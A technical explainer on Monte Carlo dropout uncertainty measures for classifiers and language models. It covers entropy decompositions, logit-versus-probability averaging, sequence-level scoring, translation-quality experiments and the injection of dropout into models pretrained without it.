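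The entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual passes is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits this split to Neil Houlsby and colleagues. Mutual information is how much the correct label would be expected to reveal about the weights.

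Probability variance is epistemic too. For one class, the law of total variance gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) × Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) + (1/T) × Σ_t (p_t − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome under the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the variance within passes, and the second is the probability variance. Sampled maximum probability is also a total score, since it equals 50% in both cases above.

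The text of Vazhentsev and colleagues' paper swaps the labels for two of these scores, describing sampled maximum probability as epistemic and BALD as a measure of total uncertainty. It correctly describes probability variance as epistemic. The formulas are also correct, so the error affects how a reader interprets the results but not the results themselves.

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (Liu, Benjamin and Zador, 2025) uses the standard labels. It computes the average entropy and the mutual information for individual tokens in models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Mutual information correlated more with the model's loss on the actual next token, and average entropy correlated more with the entropy of the model's output. This roughly fits the labels, but it is weak support because a high loss can also come from an unlucky draw among several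 good continuations. All these labels also assume that the masks behave like draws from the posterior, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

### How the scores are related when the spread is small

Take two classes, with a logit gap d and a probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) for the first class. The slope of P with respect to d is P(1−P). When the gap moves only a little between passes, the probability moves by about that slope times as much, and so

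probability variance ≈ (P(1−P))² × variance of the gap

Mutual information depends on how sharply the entropy curve bends. The second derivative of the two-class entropy is −1/(P(1−P)). Expanding the entropy of each pass around the averaged probability, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

mutual information ≈ probability variance / (2P(1−P)) ≈ ½ × P(1−P) × variance of the gap

So both scores are the gap variance multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. Probability variance uses the square of this factor, so it shrinks faster.

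Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, had already linked probability variance to mutual information to explain why variance, the simpler score, worked about as well in practice. They expanded the logarithm around a probability of 1, which makes mutual information approximately equal to the sum of the classes' probability variances. With two classes, this sum is twice the variance of either class's probability. The expansion above also gives a multiple of 2 at P = 0.5, but about 5.6 at P = 0.9 and about 50 at P = 0.99. The two scores therefore rank inputs similarly when predicted probabilities are near 0.5, but can disagree badly when they are near 0 or 1.

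For many classes, P(1−P) becomes a matrix. Let p be the vector of averaged probabilities and

J = diag(p) − p pᵀ

with entries p_i(1−p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. A small change in the logits, multiplied by J, gives the change in the probabilities. The approximations become

covariance matrix of the probabilities ≈ J S J

mutual information ≈ ½ × trace(J S)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, arrive at a matching expression from the side of the weights. They treat the posterior as Gaussian and obtain half a trace as an approximate upper bound on the information that a label provides.

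Written out, the trace has a simple reading:

mutual information ≈ ½ × Σ_i p_i × variance of (z_i − Σ_j p_j z_j)

This is again a variance of centred logits, but the centre is now the probability-weighted average. Shifts common to all logits cancel, and 50,000 improbable tokens no longer move the centre much. The formula needs only the recorded logits, not the full matrix S.

A related score comes from Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their Bregman Information works directly on logits. Write LSE(z) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The score is

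(1/T) × Σ_t LSE(z_t) − LSE(z̄)

Adding a constant to all the logits on one pass raises both terms by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. With two classes, the score depends only on the gap between the two logits on each pass. Since J is also the matrix of second derivatives of LSE, the score is again approximately ½ × trace(J S) when the spread is small. Unlike logit variance, it therefore shrinks when the model is confident, even though it also measures spread among logits.

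These approximations all fail when the spread is wide. For example, the three functions sketched in the first section had gaps of 8, 1 and −6. Their mutual information is 0.48 nats, but the small-spread formula gives about 4.0 nats, well above the two-class maximum of 0.693.

### A worked example

Suppose five passes give logit gaps of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2. The mean is 2 and the squared deviations add up to 2, so the sample variance is 2/4 = 0.5. The probabilities of the leading class are 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3%, 88.1% and 88.1%, and their average is 86.5%.

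The entropy of that average is 0.395 nats. The entropies of the single passes are 0.582, 0.365, 0.191, 0.365 and 0.365, which average 0.374. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.022 nats, so nearly all the uncertainty here counts as aleatoric. The probability variance is 0.0053.

The approximations come close. P(1−P) is 0.117. Mutual information and probability variance are both averages over the T = 5 passes, so the gap variance should also use a divisor of 5, which makes it 0.4. The formulas then give 0.023 for mutual information and 0.0054 for probability variance. A divisor of 4 would make the gap variance 0.5 and raise the results to 0.029 and 0.0068, so it is worth checking which divisor a piece of software uses.

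Now add 6 to every gap:

| Score | Gaps 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 | Gaps 7, 8, 9, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged probability | 86.5% | 99.96% |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.395 | 0.0036 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.022 | 0.00008 |
| Bregman Information (nats) | 0.022 | 0.00007 |
| Probability variance | 0.0053 | 0.00000007 |

The dropout masks change the gap by exactly as much as before, but mutual information falls by a factor of about 280 and probability variance by a factor of about 75,000.

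### When a vanishing score is useful

Whether the scores should be near zero depends on whether the confident probabilities can be trusted. If they can, the prediction in the right-hand column is safe. Even the least favourable pass gives the leading class 99.9%, so no mask came close to changing the answer. Someone choosing examples to label would also want the mutual information to be low here, so that they could skip this example, because its label would almost certainly be the expected one and would teach the model little.

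A language model produces many tokens whose logit gap is large under every dropout mask but varies from one mask to the next. After "the United States of", for example, the gap between "America" and its nearest rival might vary between 12 and 18. The token would look very uncertain if scored by the variance of this gap, but its mutual information would be close to zero.

But a score that shrinks as confidence rises is a poor check on whether that confidence is justified. Gal and Ghahramani were concerned about networks that extrapolate to large logits far from their data. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a confident average guarantees a low score whether the answer is right or wrong. They make this point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The usual ways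 of making them also lower the entropy, and therefore the upper bound on mutual information. The bound is just as low for a hallucinated name with a probability of 99.9%. Gap variance has no upper bound, so it could be high in such cases. A later section covers experiments on whether it is high for wrong answers.

However, gap variance depends on the size of the logits, and doubling every logit multiplies it by four. By the single-unit formula in the previous section, a large gap may also come with a large variance, even on a question the model reliably answers correctly. Dividing the mean gap by its standard deviation removes the dependence on scale. In the example, this ratio is 2.8 before the shift and 11.3 after it, so by this score the more confident prediction again counts as safer. No single formula removes both problems, so it seems sensible to record the logits themselves and compare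 several scores on the same passes.

### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

The prediction also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the softmax. Averaging the five gaps in the first column and then applying the softmax gives 88.1%, whereas averaging the five probabilities gives 86.5%. For the gaps of 8, 1 and −6, the two methods give 73% and 58%.

If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve with variance v, averaging the probabilities has about the same effect as dividing the mean gap by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the softmax, an approximation from the 1990s. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.4, the reduced gap is 1.86 and the probability is 86.5%, as in the example. Logit variance therefore lowers the stated confidence when probabilities are averaged, but has no effect when logits are averaged.

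Some shortcuts for averaging softmax probabilities accidentally remove the effect of logit variance. If each logit has independent Gaussian noise with the same variance, the average of its exponential is exp(mean + half the variance). Putting those averages into the softmax multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes this as a constant shift in the logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. Averaging the actual probabilities would preserve the effect of the variance.

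*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) notes that adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Averaging logits therefore gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, so one extreme pass can bring a class's probability close to zero. If two passes give a class 50% and a third has a logit gap of −20, averaging probabilities gives 33% and averaging logits gives 0.13%.

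The Bayesian argument in the previous section is for averaging probabilities, but many implementations, including *UAT-LITE*, average logits. When the only active dropout layer sits just before a linear output layer, the scaling of the surviving units makes the mean logit over all masks exactly equal to the logit from an ordinary pass without dropout. With enough passes, averaging logits therefore gives the same prediction as the model without dropout, and its confidence adds no information to the softmax baseline.

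The choice of mean has made little difference to the accuracy of dropout networks. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) averaged the predictions of small networks over all 2²⁰ (about a million) dropout masks, using both kinds of mean. Across seven tasks, the two means' test errors never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Results for separately trained models are more mixed. On CREMA-D, a set of audiovisual emotion recordings, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found logit averaging the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging did worst, though it improved when each model's logits were first rescaled to fit held-out data. But Gruber and Buettner cite work by Neha Gupta and colleagues in which averaging probabilities reduced the overall error further.

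*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a case where logit averaging is exactly right. Two models each have evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but each overstates it as 16 to 1, doubling the log-odds. Averaging their logits gives 16 to 1, which is the correct result of combining the two pieces of evidence (4 × 4). This argument doesn't apply to dropout, because the passes all come from one set of trained weights and contribute no separate evidence.

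Bregman Information suits logit averaging because it equals the average loss of the individual passes minus the loss of the logit-averaged prediction, whatever the correct label is. In the worked example, if the leading class is correct, the five passes have an average loss of 0.149 and the averaged logits have a loss of 0.127, so the Bregman Information is 0.022.

Mutual information is calculated from averaged probabilities. In the worked example, substituting the logit-averaged prediction into the formula gives 0.365 − 0.374 = −0.009, but mutual information cannot be negative.

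### Why absolute values do not transfer

A gap variance of 0.5 can indicate different amounts of uncertainty in two models, or in one model at two dropout rates. In a single linear layer, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.25, even with the same weights and input. In a deep network, the increase depends on all the layers between the dropout and the output. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), which deals with image models, warns that a poorly chosen rate can leave the uncertainty badly calibrated, and that finding a good one may take an extensive search. It also tries dropout in different places, such as before the last layer only or throughout the final part of the network, and the placement changes the spread too.

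Models also differ in the scale of their logits, partly because of measures that keep training stable. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, uses what Stollenwerk and colleagues call logit soft-capping. It replaces each logit z with c × tanh(z/c), where c is 30 by default, so no logit can exceed 30 in absolute value. Logits near zero stay almost the same, but around an original logit of 30 the function's slope is 0.42, so the cap reduces a small variance to about 18% of its value. Other models use z-loss, a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which keeps logits down during training and slightly changes their spread.

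Scores based on probabilities have fixed limits, but they are no easier to compare than logit variances. The maximum entropy over C classes is log C, which is 0.69 for two classes and 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. The formula for probability variance divides by C, so the same disagreement between two tokens scores 25,000 times lower with a 50,000-token vocabulary than with two classes. Logit scale also affects these scores, because it determines how close the probabilities are to 0 and 1. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) therefore rescales the logits before using the entropy of the averaged prediction to measure uncertainty.

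Two models can still be compared fairly on how well they rank their own errors, but a threshold set for one can't be reused for the other. Gruber and Buettner instead compute the score for each held-out example and set the threshold at, say, the value that 90% of the scores fall below. With MC dropout, the threshold would need to be recomputed whenever the model, the dropout rate or the position of the dropout layers changes. It should also be computed with the same number of passes (T) as the system in use, because some scores, including Bregman Information, are too low on average when T is small.

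## Scoring generated text

The scores so far apply to a single prediction. A generated answer is a chain of predictions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × … × p(y_L | y_1, …, y_{L−1})

Here L is the number of tokens, and every factor also depends on the prompt. Applying MC dropout here requires choosing which text to score and how long to keep each dropout mask.

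### One fixed answer, or one answer per mask

One way to score generated text is to have the model write an answer with dropout off, then run that answer through the network T times under different dropout masks, recording the probability of every token on each pass. A transformer can process all the tokens together because they are already known. The other way is to have each masked network write its own answer, token by token, and measure how much the T answers differ. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used both methods in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* and noted that rescoring one answer takes less time than generating new ones.

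Passes that score a fixed answer are easy to compare because they all use the same preceding tokens. But the probability of one answer can stay the same across passes even when they disagree about the alternatives. Suppose every mask gives the surname "Harris" 30% on the stationmaster question, but some masks give the other 70% to "Clarke" and others give it to "Webb". The probability of "Harris" then has zero variance. Mutual information at that token would reveal the disagreement because it uses the whole distribution. Generating a separate answer with each masked network would also reveal it.

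When the networks write separate answers, the texts soon diverge. The fifth token of one answer then follows different words from the fifth token of another, so comparing their logits is not very informative, and the score has to be based on a comparison of the finished answers.

### How long a mask should last

Separate masks at each token cause the same mismatch in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The usual practice was to draw new masks at each step and leave the connections between steps without dropout. To remove the mismatch, Gal and Ghahramani drew one set of weights per sequence in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), so the same units stay off from the first token to the last.

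*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) showed that new masks also have a variational derivation, but only for a model with a separate set of weights at every step. For training, the choice between shared and new masks seems to matter little. Melis and colleagues tuned both versions extensively on a standard set of news text, and their larger network reached a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.0 with shared masks and 56.9 with new ones. They report that Gal and Ghahramani's earlier results showed a gap of about 15 points.

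The choice between one mask per answer and a new mask per token matters more for an uncertainty score. If a mask stands for one model that training might have produced, that model should generate the whole answer. Any error in the model about the stationmaster then affects every token about him. With a new mask per token, a different network generates each token, and the spread measures how sensitive individual tokens are to noise.

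The variance of an answer's log-probability depends on whether dropout uses new masks at each token or one mask for the whole answer. This variance is the sum of the tokens' variances plus twice the sum of their pairwise covariances. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens whose log-probabilities each have a variance of 0.01. If the masks affect each token independently, the total variance is 0.2. If one mask moves all the log-probabilities up or down together by the same amount, it is 4. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens divides these variances by 400, giving 0.0005 and 0.01. With independent effects, the variance of the average log-probability per token therefore shrinks as answers get longer, even if the model is no more certain. A real transformer with new masks at each token probably falls between these two cases, because noise at one position reaches later positions through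 attention.

### Stored keys and values

Language models generate text quickly partly because they reuse earlier computations. In each attention layer, every token has a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens use. The network stores these vectors, so at each step it computes them only for the newest token (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). This works because the internal states of past tokens do not depend on later ones (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026).

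Those states depend on the mask, however. If one mask lasts for the whole answer, the stored vectors stay valid, but each mask needs its own set, including the vectors for the prompt. If the mask changes at each token, the software can either recompute all the earlier tokens under the new mask, which loses the computation saved by storing vectors, or keep the vectors computed under old masks, so that the answer comes from a mixture of networks. Switching on standard dropout layers and generating text as usual produces this mixture.

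Holding a mask means drawing it once for each dropout layer, saving it, and applying it at every position, including those in the prompt. Each of the T networks normally needs its own keys and values. But if dropout is active only after the last attention layer, the masks don't affect the keys and values, so all T networks can share one set while they process the same text.

### Sampling masks and sampling tokens

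Answers can also vary with dropout off, because generation software often chooses tokens at random. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature, applies the softmax and draws the next token from the resulting distribution. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The network is the same for every answer, so the variation reflects the spread of its output distribution. That spread includes aleatoric uncertainty, as in the question about the English Civil War, and any ignorance that shows up as probability divided among several names. Dropout masks change the network itself, and researchers usually interpret the resulting variation as epistemic uncertainty.

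Like the dropout rate, the temperature affects the score. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) varied it between 0.1 and 1.0 for several scores that compare sampled answers. For the language model Falcon-40B, one of these scores worked best at 0.6 on trivia questions and at 0.3 on arithmetic problems. Their remedy, which involves no dropout despite the similar name, uses a different temperature for each answer to a question. On average, it fell 3.8% short of the best temperature for each test, compared with 5.3% for a single temperature chosen for doing well on other tests.

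If masked networks also sample their tokens, variation from the masks mixes with variation from sampling. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, removes the sampling variation, but the resulting score is still not purely epistemic. On the Civil War question, a mask that moves the probability of "Royalists" from 50.1% to 49.9% changes the whole answer although the networks' probabilities barely differ, while a mask that moves the probability of "Canberra" from 95% to 60% leaves the text unchanged.

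### From tokens to whole answers

Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a fifty-token answer 0.5%. The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, which gives −0.105 in both cases.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested averaging uncertainty scores over tokens in English–German translation. They measured how well the scores picked out poor translations, using the prediction–rejection ratio (1 is perfect). When the score was the translation's log-probability, averaging raised the ratio from 0.31 to 0.47.

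Averaging can also hide a serious error. Suppose 49 tokens have a probability of 99% and one, an invented name, has 5%. The average log-probability is −0.07, which is higher than if every token had a probability of 90%. Fomicheva and colleagues give a real example of two Estonian–English translations with average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48. Human raters scored the first 62 out of 100 and the second 1 out of 100. In the second translation, the common function words had very high probabilities, but the words that carried the meaning had low ones.

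### Mutual information for sequences

The mutual information formula from the previous section also works for whole answers. P_t(y) is now the probability of answer y under mask t, held throughout, P̄(y) is its average over the T masks, and each entropy is a sum over all possible answers. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of length 20, so nobody can compute the sum. Malinin and Gales estimate it by sampling. Applied to masks, their estimator works like this:

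1. Draw a mask and let that network sample an answer y.
2. Compute the probability of y under all T masks and average them to get P̄(y).
3. Record (1/L) × log(P_t(y) / P̄(y)), where P_t is the network that wrote the answer.
4. Repeat with other masks and answers, and average the results.

The logarithm is large when a network assigns its own answer a much higher probability than the other networks do. Dividing by L gives a score per token.

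Generating separate answers from each network takes a lot of computation, so Malinin and Gales also propose an estimate that needs less. At each token, it averages the networks' predictions, draws the next token from that average, and records the single-token mutual information. The score is the mean over tokens, and it does not converge to the true sequence-level value no matter how many answers one samples.

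A three-token example shows why. Suppose two masked networks answer the stationmaster question, each position has two possible tokens, and earlier tokens do not affect later ones. The networks give these probabilities to the answer "George W Harris":

| Token | Mask A | Mask B | Average | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.368 |
| W | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
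| Harris | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.368 |

The whole answer has a probability of 72.9% under mask A and 0.9% under mask B, for an average of 36.9%. Averaging the two masks' probabilities at each token and then multiplying gives 22.5%. Drawing a new mask for each token and reprocessing the preceding text with it would also give 22.5% on average. Keeping the same mask for the whole answer preserves the tendency of "George" and "Harris" to appear together.

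Over all eight possible answers, the entropy of the averaged distribution is 1.490 nats and the average entropy of the two networks is 0.975. The mutual information is therefore 0.514 nats, or 0.171 per token. Adding up the token-level values gives 0.736 nats, which is too high because identifying which of two networks generated the answer provides at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. The sum counts one disagreement twice, since "George" already makes mask A the likely source and "Harris" then adds little information.

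Malinin and Gales tested these scores on ensembles of ten separately trained translation models, so their results apply to dropout only by analogy. The averaged model's log-probability for its own translation identified poor translations best, with a ratio of 0.46 for English–German and 0.39 for English–French. Mutual information, estimated using the method that takes less computation, reached 0.27 and 0.30. Disagreement among the models was more useful for unfamiliar input, which a later section covers.

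They also found that averaging at each token gave slightly better translations and more robust uncertainty scores than averaging over whole sequences, even though only whole-sequence averaging treats each answer as the work of one model. They could not explain this, but suspect that beam search favours token-level averages because it builds a translation token by token. Quality was also hard to measure, because they scored translations by word overlap with a reference translation, which penalises good translations that use other words.

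### What the translation experiments found

Fomicheva and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments. They trained translation models for six language pairs, on 564,000 to 23.7 million sentence pairs, and had professional translators rate the output from 0 to 100. They ran 30 forward passes with a dropout rate of 0.3, the same rate used in training, though going beyond 10 passes helped very little.

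Their baseline was the average log-probability per token from an ordinary pass. Two of the dropout scores were the mean and the variance of this quantity across masks, for a fixed translation. For another, each masked network wrote its own translation, and the score was the average similarity between pairs, measured by the word-matching metric Meteor. The table shows correlations with human ratings on 1,000 test sentences per pair, with the sign for variance reversed so that higher is better throughout:

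| Language pair | Ordinary probability | Mean over masks | Variance over masks | Similarity of translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.307 | 0.513 |
| Nepali–English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.299 | 0.600 |
| Estonian–English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.356 | 0.612 |
| Romanian–English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.332 | 0.669 |
| English–German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| English–Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.313 |

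The mean over masks predicted translation quality better than the ordinary probability on all six language pairs, while the variance predicted it worse on all six. This result fits poorly with the theory, which uses the variance to measure epistemic uncertainty. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that the variance ignores how probable the translation was. A translation with a low probability under every mask has a low variance but is probably still bad.

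The mean log-probability over masks reflects both low probability and disagreement between masks, though, because it averages logarithms. In the three-token example, the average of the two log-probabilities for the whole answer is −2.51, whereas the logarithm of the average probability is −1.00. The difference of 1.51 is a penalty for disagreement. When the spread is small, this penalty is approximately half the variance of the log-probability. Malinin and Gales divide the same difference by answer length and average it over answers to get a score they call reverse mutual information.

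A single pass without dropout achieved some of the same gain. For Sinhala, the average entropy of the token distributions had a correlation of 0.457, almost the same as the mean over masks. For German, the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities had a correlation of 0.264, slightly better than any dropout score. Dropout had its clearest advantage on Estonian, where the best single-pass score was 0.486. In a separate test on 400 Estonian sentences, the mean over masks had a correlation of 0.53, close to the 0.54 of an ensemble of four separately trained models.

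*Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021), a later paper on translation quality, uses equivalents of the mean, variance and similarity scores as features, alongside others that come from adding noise.

Developers typically train chat models without dropout, so Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*, varied the random decoding or the system prompt over 10 passes instead of using dropout masks. They compared the resulting scores with ratings by GPT-4. The mean again did better than the variance. With random decoding, the average correlation for Llama 2 was 0.49 for the mean and 0.30 for the variance. The variance of token probabilities within a single answer had a correlation of 0.61. Huang and colleagues suggest that 10 passes may have been too few.

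In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty about weights to choose an output as well as to score it. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a method that learns a Gaussian posterior over the added weights, and drew four models from it. Each model generated candidates, and the system picked the one most similar on average to all the others. On English–German translation, this scored 20.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, compared with 19.7 for a single model at the posterior's mean. On news summaries, word overlap rose from 33.0 to 33.4, but a model trained in the ordinary way scored 33.6.

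Average similarity among candidates also helped in deciding when to decline a translation. Even a single model gave a usable signal when the candidates were randomly sampled, but it failed completely when they came from beam search. With beam search, token-level averaging could also be unreliable, while combining whole sequences worked much better. This gives some support for treating each answer as the output of one model, although the evidence comes from Gaussian noise on weights and separately trained models, not dropout.

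### Different words, same meaning

Suppose five sampled answers are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, of course" and "Sydney". Four of them make the same claim, but all five are different strings, so the entropy over strings is log 5, or 1.61 nats. Daheim and colleagues note that even a large sample will probably contain any given string only once, and exact matching treats two sentences that differ only in punctuation as separate answers.

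Sequence-level mutual information has the same weakness. If one masked network always writes "Canberra" and another always writes "The capital is Canberra", the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, even though both networks give the same answer. Word-matching scores reduce this problem but introduce another, because "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their four words despite giving different answers. Fomicheva and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of translations partly reflects how many good translations a sentence has.

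Semantic entropy, which Cecere and colleagues credit to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), groups answers by meaning. A separate model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, and the score is the entropy over groups. A discrete version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs no access to probabilities. In the example, the groups have shares of 80% and 20%, and the entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.50 nats. The result depends on the grouping model, and one that treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" as different claims will bring back some of the false disagreement.

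Semantic entropy is normally computed from answers sampled at a temperature from one unmasked network, so it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Masks could separate them. Each masked network would generate several answers, the grouping model would sort them all together, and the mutual information formula would treat the groups as classes. As with single predictions, the result would be near zero on the Civil War question, and high on the stationmaster question if each network consistently gave a different surname.

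Estimating epistemic uncertainty this way requires several answers per mask. With only one, each network appears certain, so all the variation counts as epistemic. On the Civil War question, where the true epistemic uncertainty is zero, the estimate over many masks would be 0.69 nats with one answer per mask, 0.35 with two and about 0.05 with ten. Ten answers under each of ten masks would mean generating 100 answers per question.

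## Switching dropout on in a finished language model

Many recent open models have a dropout rate of zero, so putting their dropout layers back into training mode changes nothing. All T passes return the same logits, and every score of disagreement between passes is zero, which a user could mistake for complete certainty. To get any variation between passes, the user has to add dropout that the developers probably never trained the model with, and it is then unclear what the variation measures.

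### Where dropout sits in a transformer

A transformer keeps a running total for each token, a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), and each block adds its output to the total. Dropout can act at several points:

| Position | What a mask sets to zero |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Some of the numbers that represent each input token |
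| Attention weights | A token's links to some of the tokens it draws on |
| Block outputs | Parts of what an attention or feed-forward block adds to the running total |
| Classification head | Parts of the final vector, just before the layer that scores the classes |
| Adapters | Parts of the input to small matrices added for fine-tuning |

The effect of a given dropout rate depends on where it is applied. Dropping part of an embedding removes it from the running total before any layer has used it, whereas dropping part of a block's output leaves intact what the other blocks added. Dropout on attention weights can cut a token off from the earlier token it weights most heavily. For example, if a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three earlier tokens and a mask at a rate of 0.1 removes the first, the usual scaling raises the others to 0.22 and 0.11, so the weights add up to 0.33 instead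 of 1. If the classification head is one linear layer and no other dropout is active, the single-unit formula from earlier gives the exact variance of each class's logit from a single pass, without sampling.

The software determines in which of these positions a user can switch on dropout. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2*, part of a widely used library for running open models, sets a dropout rate of 0.1 for GPT-2's embeddings, attention weights and block outputs, and has a separate setting for an optional prediction head. Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation page, which covers Meta's Llama models, lists only one dropout setting, which applies to the attention weights and defaults to zero. Raising it to 0.1 produces a spread, but masks on attention weights do not fit the Bayesian derivation. Anyone who wants dropout elsewhere in a Llama model has to add it to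 the code.

### Which models had dropout in training

The language models of 2018 to 2020 generally used dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) list BERT, GPT-2 and T5 as using a rate of 0.1, and note that the report on the first LLaMA models doesn't mention dropout. Newer configurations also suggest a move away from dropout. Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B and NVIDIA's configuration class for DeepSeek V4 both set attention dropout to zero. Configurations are weaker evidence than a training report, though, because they give the rate the software uses when it loads the model, and the developer may have trained with a different one.

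Developers stopped using dropout mainly because they stopped repeating data. A network overfits when it trains on the same examples many times. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that developers typically train even the largest and most expensive models for at most one epoch, or one pass through the data, which leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout does any harm under these conditions. They trained BERT and two models from Pythia, an open family of text-generating models, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The Pythia models had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Some runs used dropout only for the first 35% of training, and this was also worse than using none. Models trained without dropout were better at predicting held-out text, at grammar tests and, after fine-tuning, at answering questions about a passage. They were marginally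 better at judging whether one sentence implies another. On the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly than without dropout. The largest model tested is far smaller than today's large models, but the results are consistent with what the developers of those models already do.

Dropout may return to pretraining as new text becomes scarce. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first epoch and raising the rate as the data repeat, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for training on repeated text. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout when they fine-tuned their models, including those pretrained without it, because fine-tuning went over the data two or three times.

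### What the spread measures without dropout training

The Bayesian argument for MC dropout assumes that the weights were trained with random masks. If a model was trained with a dropout rate of zero, only the full network was fitted to the data. Masking it then produces networks that were never fitted, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble draws from the posterior. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, names this as a limitation of applying MC dropout directly to pretrained models.

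The single-unit formula shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, an output of 2 made up of ten equal contributions had a variance of 0.044 at a dropout rate of 0.1. If the same output comes from contributions of 12 and −10, the variance is 27. Ordinary training doesn't favour the first arrangement, because both give the same output and therefore the same loss, but dropout training penalises the second heavily.

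Dropout then measures only how much an output changes when random parts of the network are removed. This may still be useful. If training text repeats a fact thousands of times, the network might store it in a way that survives the loss of a few units, while a guess about the stationmaster's name might change easily. But a network could also store a well-known fact in one place, where a dropout mask could remove it.

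Liu, Bauer and Manning offer indirect evidence on how dropout masks affect models pretrained without dropout. They used an editing technique called MEND to change individual facts in BERT models, and it succeeded more often in models pretrained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to overwrite. If so, models pretrained without dropout have fewer spare copies, and masks will disrupt more of the facts they store. However, a second editing technique worked equally well on both kinds of model, and the researchers did not look for the copies directly.

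### Adding dropout afterwards

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied switching dropout on in networks that predict quantities and were trained without it. They call this injected dropout, as opposed to embedded dropout, which is also used during training. They argue that only a narrow range of dropout rates is usable. At higher rates, the predictions deteriorate quickly because the weights never adapted to missing units. At very low rates, the predictions stay accurate, but their spread is far too small to match the errors.

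They remedy this by choosing a low dropout rate and multiplying the variance by a constant. To compute the constant, they divide the squared error on each held-out example by its variance and average the results. Suppose three predictions have squared errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25 and variances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05. The ratios are 20, 10 and 5, so the constant is about 11.7. They found rescaled injected dropout competitive with embedded dropout on eight standard regression datasets and five sets of crowd photographs in which the network counts people.

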